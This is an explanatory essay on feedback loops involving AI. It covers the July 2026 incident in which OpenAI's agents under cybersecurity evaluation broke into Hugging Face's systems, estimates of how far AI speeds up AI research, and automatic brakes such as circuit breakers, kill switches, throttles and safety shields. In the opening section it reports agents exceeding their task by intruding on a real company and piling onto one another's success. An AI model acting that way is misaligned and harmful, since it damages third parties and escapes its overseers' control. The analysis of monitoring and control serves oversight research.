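In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face's co-founder told Reuters, as Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The later dates in this timeline are from the technical report by OpenAI, except for the public admission, which Reuters also reported:

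| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents intrude on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were responsible |

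Detection took most of the time. Eight days passed between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's alert, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Diagnosis took about another day. OpenAI stopped the evaluations soon after it began investigating the alert, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. But the intrusion had ended six days before the alert, so even an instant shutdown on 19 July could not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face.

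The volume of data staff had to monitor may explain part of the delay. People familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once, producing data that staff sometimes struggle to monitor, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. The company later acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

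Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, with the help of a language model that sorts security signals from routine noise. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes how the company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. A human team would need a long time to work through a log of that length, so software can speed up detection and diagnosis as well as cause the problem.

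The number of agents involved in the July case also grew. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an outside analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part. They joined steadily, and hundreds followed up one agent's success within hours, so agents were clearly building on each other's work.

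That does not show that the loop gain was above one. If 300 agents read the same message and act on it, participation jumps from one to 300 in a single step, even if none of the 300 recruits anyone else. In their written reasoning, the agents most often gave curiosity about how the test was scored as their reason for joining. So they may have acted alike because they had the same task, as the simulated trading agents did when they all sold on one headline. To measure the gain, investigators would need to know how many other agents each new participant drew in.

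## AI that speeds up AI research

The agents that broke into Hugging Face built on one another's work, but they did not improve the models they ran on. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, is a longer loop. Each cycle takes weeks or months, because somebody has to find an improvement, test it and train a model that uses it.

Research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. The loop runs away only if AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

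### A race between output and difficulty

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of computing power can do. It doubles when better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers. The standard model of the loop depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and nobody adds chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research done per month. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. If *r* is 1.2, it needs 1.78 times as much, done at twice the speed, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long.

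Here is what follows if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Second doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

Efficiency keeps growing in every row, but the pace of progress runs away only when *r* is above one. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 1.12 if *r* is 1.2 and by 0.74 if *r* is 0.7, so these factors are the loop gain. If the gain stays above one, it produces the faster-than-exponential growth described earlier, until training time or the physical limits of efficiency stop it.

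### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled over a past period by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled. Effort is harder to measure than efficiency. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled four times, *r* is 1.5. But if effort really doubled seven times, because the researchers also had better tools and more chips, *r* is 0.86, and the forecast changes from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

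Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two of the main papers on this question in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from past progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without new chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. It gives a chance of about 60% that, once AI can do all the research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that more than ten years of progress would.

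The top and bottom rows of the table, 9,000 years and 15 months, correspond to the ends of their range for *r*. If *r* is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of exceeding one.

These estimates may also be too high for a world with fixed compute, because past progress happened while compute was growing enormously. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain in efficiency depends on scale. The biggest advance, the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, saves a larger share of compute in larger models, so its measured gain would have been much smaller if models had not grown.

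Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They got conflicting results from two models of the same data. In the first, researchers and compute can replace each other, which favours a runaway loop. The second model allows for the growing size of the experiments that matter. In that model, adding more of either helps little without more of the other, which counts heavily against a runaway loop.

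### Code, and what people say about their own speed

By 2026, companies were publishing data on this feedback loop. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

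Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

People give larger estimates when asked directly. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes this from every employee doing all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which it calls very unlikely. By October, informal polls on the company's chat system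 put the output figure at around 12 times.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's 2025 randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, also gave it good reason for doubt. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks with or without AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had saved them 20%. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

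### Tests of research skill

Tests with a fixed goal don't rely on people's impressions, and they show much larger gains than a few years ago. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up a small training program as much as possible. In May 2025 the best model made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 the best model made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

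Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

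Research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, is harder to automate. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong path. A second model, given the outcome of each session, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the increase is more informative than either percentage.

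Claude has also improved at open-ended engineering problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Its success rate on these reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the rate can also change when staff give Claude different kinds of work.

### Two years of progress in one

None of these tests measures how much faster a company improves its models. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic, where its staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence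 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied it by about 1.7, which is a large effect for a whole company but far below 12.

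The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

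The estimated acceleration depends on the analysis. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across other reasonable analytical choices, and 1.4 times when every developer's models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted the scores and found that a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits them quite well.

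The cause is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving twice as fast in 2024, with the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI systems doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and looks much the same, with a roughly straight trend line whose slope suddenly doubled. The same change in training may have caused it.

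According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR replies to explanations of this kind that a breakthrough or a hiring spree could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The OpenAI case weakens that reply, since the faster pace there lasted too. METR's 80% may still be about right, because METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but nobody can tell from the published scores alone.

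### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

A second set of measurements comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, falls as its predictions improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model 47%.

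*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

OpenAI attributes the sevenfold acceleration, which resembles a runaway loop, mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and only in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a plausible explanation of why the change could look so abrupt. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and around March 2026 it released the accumulated improvements in one model, with plenty of unused compute available for the next ones. If so, the earlier trend was unusually slow, which makes the later one look steeper. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity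 As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Loss also does not capture much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

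In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss broke from its trend while two broader measures of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, whereas loss measures one prediction at a time. The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved quickly, but poor evidence that AI caused the improvement or that overall capability sped up sevenfold.

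OpenAI's models went from producing little original mathematics to solving many problems within one upgrade, and the company warns that a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. If so, the gain could jump between one model and the next, and a smooth extrapolation from the past would miss it. The comparison is weakened by deep learning's greater reliance on experiments, as OpenAI partly concedes. Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it exists, but researchers have to train a model to find out whether a training method works.

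### What lowers the gain

When AI speeds up one part of AI research, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If coding takes half the time, making it eight times as fast makes the whole process about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

More code doesn't bring a proportional gain in results. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic's eightfold figure counts only code that was good enough to merge, so this finding does not simply halve it. But the finding shows that code can pass its tests and still be of little use, and a large rise in code can come with a moderate rise in the pace of research.

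Compute is probably the most important limit. In the growth model with *r* at 1.2, each doubling of the AI workforce has to speed up research by a factor of at least 1.78, or progress slows. If the factor is only 1.5 because the extra researchers have to wait for chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and a loop that would have run away slows down even though the AI researchers are just as good.

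Better research taste would ease the compute shortage, because a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment can learn as much as one with twice as many chips. Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests that models' research taste is improving, but it did not measure how much compute their choices would save.

In its essay, Anthropic reported that Claude still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research. People were still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

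Anthropic responds to the objection that judgement about research directions matters most by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. This is a reasonable argument for a faster pace but a weaker one for a feedback gain above one, because if people still choose the directions, their time becomes the limit once the rest of the work takes little time.

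Experiments take time as well as chips. Agents can run many small tests at once, but some improvements show up only in large models. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. New models can appear more often than that because runs overlap. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

People who review the work also slow the loop. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and already has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Unlike a chip shortage, human review is a limit that a company can choose to remove, and competition gives it a reason to. Removing it raises the loop's gain and takes away the people most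 likely to notice that something is wrong.

These limits can weaken quickly. In the example above, AI that does half the work can at most double the pace, while AI that does nine tenths of it can multiply the pace by up to ten. So even if years of partial automation speed up research only slowly, automating the last part could speed it up much more. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

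### Is the gain above one?

The loop almost certainly exists. AI writes most of Anthropic's code and runs many of its experiments, and METR estimates that it substantially speeds up improvement in the company's models. OpenAI reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. People still direct the research at both companies, so the growth model's assumption of full automation doesn't yet hold.

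No one knows whether the gain exceeds one. AI can double a company's pace without causing a runaway if the pace rises once and then stays level. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 fit a straight line, as they would after a single lasting speed-up. They would also fit a pace that climbed from 1.6 to 2.2 times the old one during the year, since METR's confidence interval covers that range. Published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's model reports to 1.7 in the next and 1.9 in METR's report. But METR attributes its higher figure to newer, unreleased models in its data, so the three estimates do not measure the same thing.

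A company could settle much of this by giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, holding their compute equal, and comparing how much each group improves training efficiency. Suppose the newer model can do four times as much research work on the same chips. With *r* at 1.2, its teams would have to progress 3.2 times as fast as the others for the loop to run away. If they progressed 1.5 times as fast, the gain would be well below one. The company would also need a better estimate of *r*, which it could get from its own records of research effort, compute and efficiency. No company has published such a test.

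Any measurement of the gain would apply only to the models tested, because the gain changes as AI takes over more of the work. Even a single measurement is slow. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level it treats as an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already passed the early-warning level. That finding came sixteen weeks after the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had trained two more.

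## Automatic brakes: circuit breakers, kill switches and rate limits

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating how fast one slow loop was running. A market that falls 5% in a minute leaves no time for that. People can still control a fast loop by deciding beforehand what should stop it and writing that decision into a rule that a machine carries out. The brake can then act within seconds because people have already made the decision. But the rule will also act, or fail to act, in situations that the people who wrote it did not foresee.

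### What each brake does to the loop

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given period, which lengthens the cycle. If Amazon had allowed the two booksellers one price change a week instead of one a day, the price of the book about flies would have doubled every 20 days instead of every 2.9. The gain would still have been 1.27, so the price would still have run away, but more slowly.

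A position or spending limit caps the size of the effect, like saturation at a level somebody chose. With a $200 price ceiling in either bookseller's program, both prices would have stopped rising near that level without anyone having to notice the problem.

A circuit breaker temporarily stops a system's outputs from feeding back into it. It does not change the loop's gain, so the pause helps only if something weakens the loop in the meantime, such as buyers arriving or staff finding the fault. Otherwise, growth resumes at the old rate when the pause ends.

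A kill switch ends the loop until a person starts it again. Like the other three, it does nothing about harm already done.

| Brake | What it measures | What triggers it | How fast it acts | How activity restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions in a given time | An action above the cap | Before the action | By itself, in the next period |
| Position or spending limit | Total held or spent | An action that would exceed the limit | Before the action | When the total falls or someone raises the limit |
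| Circuit breaker | Often a price | A preset threshold | Usually within seconds | After a set time, often with an auction |
| Kill switch | Whatever its operator watches | An alarm or a person's decision | At once, after that decision | When a person allows it |

### Halts for the whole US market

US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers after the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The current rule dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500 index. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, explains how it works. Every second, a computer compares the index with its value at the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds apply only before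 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day. After a halt, each share reopens with an auction on its main exchange.

The exchanges needed several attempts to find these thresholds. The 1988 rule used fixed numbers of points on the Dow, which then equalled falls of 12% and 19%. The exchanges raised the numbers in January 1997, but by much less than share prices had risen since 1988, so the first halt, on 27 October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff saw little sign that buyers had run short. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the Dow dropped another 200 points and reached the second threshold, and the market closed for the day down about 7%.

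In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the lowest threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

### Bands for single shares

The flash crash also led to a brake for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. It forbids trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% either side for shares in the main large-company indexes that cost more than $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

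If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, so most limit states ended without a pause, though there were still about 43 pauses per trading day.

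The band responds to the speed of a fall, so a price can fall a long way without reaching it if it falls slowly. A share that drops by a steady 1% a minute loses a quarter of its value in half an hour, but it is never more than about 2.5% below its five-minute average, or 3.5% at most if the reference price is slightly out of date. The simulated AI agents that sold over about four minutes avoided the pause for the same reason.

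A share can also enter a "straddle state", where the best price on one side of the market is outside the band and the best price on the other side is within it. Traders cannot use the price outside the band, but trading does not pause automatically. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found an average of 141 a day that lasted at least five minutes, and about one in seven of these lasted five hours or more. A share's main exchange may declare a pause to end a straddle state, but as of late 2016 no exchange had done so. Most of these long straddle states probably did little harm, since three quarters of them passed without a trade. But they show that a brake that depends on somebody's judgement may go unused for years.

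### The wrong measurement on 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500, the index that controls the market-wide halt, was out of date. The company that calculates it generally used only the latest price from each share's main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opened some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

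According to the SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, although the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8% and the shares held by that fund, at current prices, fell 8%. With up-to-date prices, the index would probably have fallen more than 7% and triggered a market-wide halt. It is less clear that a halt would have helped, because the fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt would have lasted longer than the rest of the fall and the rebound together.

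The brakes on single securities paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Such a fund normally costs about as much as the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This balancing loop depends on current prices for both. Nearly half of the securities the funds held did not start trading when the New York market opened, partly because of safeguards against a sell-off, and the funds' prices fell sharply.

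In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of the traders who usually supply buy and sell offers. Neither problem affected every exchange-traded product, and four fifths had no pause.

Many of the pauses also came at the wrong time. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. The price band moves down with a fund's price, so a fund rebounding from an absurdly low price hits the top of its new band, and the pause delays the correction.

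### Four halts in March 2020

The 2012 market-wide rule first halted trading in March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 drove share prices down. It did so four times in ten days, always at the 7% threshold:

| Date | Time of halt | Deepest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
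| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The circuit breakers worked. They stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The slowest part was the halt at the Chicago exchange that trades stock-index futures. The exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

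The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. It based this mainly on prices being less volatile after trading resumed. This is weak evidence because the first 15 minutes of a trading day are usually the most volatile, so prices would probably have settled somewhat after the three early halts anyway. The group was also judging rules that its own members run and trade under.

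*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing changes in trading with and without the effect of a halt. It finds that immediately after reopening, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, particularly purchases of the hardest-hit shares. Halts are meant to attract buyers, so in that respect they worked, despite the rough first minutes after reopening.

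The halts also exposed a mismatch between the stock market's circuit breakers and the limits on futures. Stock-index futures could fall no more than 5% overnight, and they had already hit that limit before three of the four halts. Nobody could then see how much further prices would drop when the stock market opened. The futures exchange has since widened its overnight limit to 7%. At the end of a halt, it also now reopens futures five minutes before shares, to give traders a starting price.

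### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck with falling shares. If enough traders do this, they push the price to the threshold and cause the halt. This is called the magnet effect. The brake adds a reinforcing loop whose gain rises as the price nears the threshold.

The best-known evidence that circuit breakers can intensify selling comes from China, which introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 and withdrew them within days. Later that year, a US advisory subcommittee cited some evidence that selling in China had intensified as prices neared a 7% limit, because traders wanted to finish before the market closed. It recommended raising the lowest US threshold back to about 10%. Something similar may have happened in the US in October 1997, when the second threshold was close to the first and reaching it would close the market for the day.

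There is also a theoretical case against circuit breakers. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and co-authors, compares the same model market with and without one, according to MIT Sloan. In the model, having a circuit breaker generally lowers prices, so it affects trading even on days when it does not halt anything.

The evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests that an approaching halt did not speed up selling. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before the halts. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07%, short of the 7% threshold for a halt. On 16 March it stopped less than a percentage point short of the next threshold, 13%. The one member of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee agreed that the first threshold could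 stay at 7%.

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached 7%. A magnet effect could explain this, but so could an ordinary selling loop of the kind that occurs in markets with no circuit breaker. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare similar falls in a market with no threshold nearby. The March halts are also a poor test because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. Only the 18 March halt followed a slide of a couple of hours, during which traders could watch prices approach the threshold.

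The two sets of results may both be right. In China and in 1997, a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day, so anyone who had to sell that day had a strong reason to rush. In 2020 the same fall halted trading for 15 minutes. If the length of the halt explains the difference, the magnet effect could return near the 20% threshold, which still closes the US market for the day. No fall has come close enough to 20% to test this.

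### Kill functions and throttles in European law

Besides market-wide halts, there are brakes inside individual firms, which European law requires of every firm that trades by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the details and supplements the MiFID II directive on financial markets. Britain has kept a version of it.

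The regulation requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order, so that it can cancel orders from one source without cancelling the rest. Because kill functionality covers only unfilled orders, Knight Capital would still have had to deal with every share it had bought or sold before using it.

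The regulation requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and about $850,000 in losses every five seconds, a small fraction of its total loss. Firms must then act "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no time limit for diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do, which took up most of Knight's 45 minutes.

Another rule in RTS 6 deals with that delay by requiring firms to use "execution throttles", which count how often a trading strategy has repeated itself. After a preset number of repeats, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff then make their decision after trading has stopped, when delay does much less harm. A throttle of 100 trades per order would have limited Knight's 212 orders to 21,200 trades instead of 4 million, even if nobody had read an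 alert.

After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, European supervisors examined the controls that trading firms use to check orders before sending them. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, says that most firms had these controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

Its non-binding advice covers two problems that also arise with AI agents. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Firms should also consider retesting an algorithm after retraining any part of it that learns, and watch for small adjustments that add up to a large change. Existing limits may no longer be suitable once the algorithm's behaviour has changed.

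### Limits that people set and machines enforce

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that machine-learning systems make mistakes people could catch, but that requiring a person to approve every decision removes the speed that made the system worth using. He compares three kinds of limits within which a machine could act freely.

The strongest automatic brake is a limit that engineers can prove safe. One model for self-driving cars allows any driving that keeps the car far enough behind the one in front to stop in time, even if the front car brakes as hard as it physically can. Suppose both cars are going at 30 metres a second, the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car can manage only 6. The rear car needs a gap of 34 metres if its reaction time is half a second, and 64 metres if it is 1.5 seconds. The slower response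 is still safe because the larger gap makes up for the delay. But such a proof requires full knowledge of how the system behaves, which nobody has for a stock market or a group of AI agents.

Manheim's second kind is a fixed rule of thumb, such as a market circuit breaker. It needs no model of the system, so it gives much less assurance.

He proposes a "dynamic safety envelope" as a compromise. People and monitoring software set the limits and revise them as conditions change, while a machine enforces them on every action. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker could feed it messages designed to make it ban innocent people, so a second program would watch for sudden changes in the data. If it found one, the first program would stop or leave the new data out of its training until people had reviewed the change.

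People then only have to keep up with changes in conditions, which are usually much slower than the machine's decisions. For example, if an agent can spend up to $1,000 a day and people need three days to revise that limit, the agent can spend at most $3,000 before they respond, however many purchases it makes. The method works less well when changes are too gradual for the detector to notice, or when nobody can express the harm as a number. Manheim called the method a stopgap and knew of no system that used it at the time.

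### Shields that allow for old information

A machine that enforces limits may act on old information. In research on AI safety, a "shield" is a program that checks each action an agent is about to take and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The usual design assumes that the shield has access to the current state of the world. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extends the method to observations that arrive late and tests it on a simple grid and in a driving simulator.

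The shield treats safety as a game against the surroundings. It looks for actions that keep the agent safe whatever the surroundings do next. When its information is late, it must also allow for everything that could have happened since. Suppose a robot has to avoid another robot on a grid, and the other robot can stay put or move one square at each step. If the last observation is one step old, the other robot could be in any of 5 squares, and the first robot has to be able to avoid them all. The number of squares rises to 13 if the observation is two steps old, and to 25 if it is three steps old.

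A longer delay therefore leaves the agent fewer safe actions, and in a crowded space it may leave none. Designers then have to slow the system down or get newer information. The guarantee also depends on a correct model of how the surroundings can change. If the other robot can move two squares at a time and the model doesn't account for this, the shield may allow a move that causes a collision.

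### Gaps between brakes

A brake in one place can shift activity to another. Limit Up-Limit Down does not cover options, and until now it has applied only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. Several US exchanges have permission to trade shares for 23 hours a day, including hours when few people trade and prices move easily. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which are due to start on 6 December 2026.

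The new bands are 20% wide for most shares, and reaching the edge does not automatically pause trading. An exchange can halt a share if it judges this necessary, and the share then stays closed until the night session ends. These rules are a first step, and the exchanges will use data from overnight trading to design permanent ones. Experience with straddle states gives reason to doubt that exchanges will call discretionary halts quickly overnight.

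The same kind of gap can arise with AI agents even without any attempt at evasion. If a company limits each agent to 100 requests an hour, but an agent can hand work to new agents, the total number of requests has no limit. A single cap on the whole group, applied at a point that all its requests must pass through, would close this gap. Such a cap is much harder to arrange for agents that work through many companies' systems.

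### When stopping is dangerous

A brake can also cause harm even when it works as intended. In 2010, trading firms' separate safeguards removed most of the buyers from the market at the same moment. RTS 6 addresses part of this problem by requiring that a firm be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. But each firm plans only for its own shutdown, and trading may still become disorderly if fifty firms shut down at once.

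Some systems are safe only while their controller is running. Without its flight computer, the X-29 at its least stable would have multiplied any deviation by about 400 in one second. If a kill switch shuts off such a controller, something else must take over at once, like a simpler backup. The same may apply to AI agents that run a power grid or a hospital's drug orders, because an abrupt stop could leave tasks half finished.

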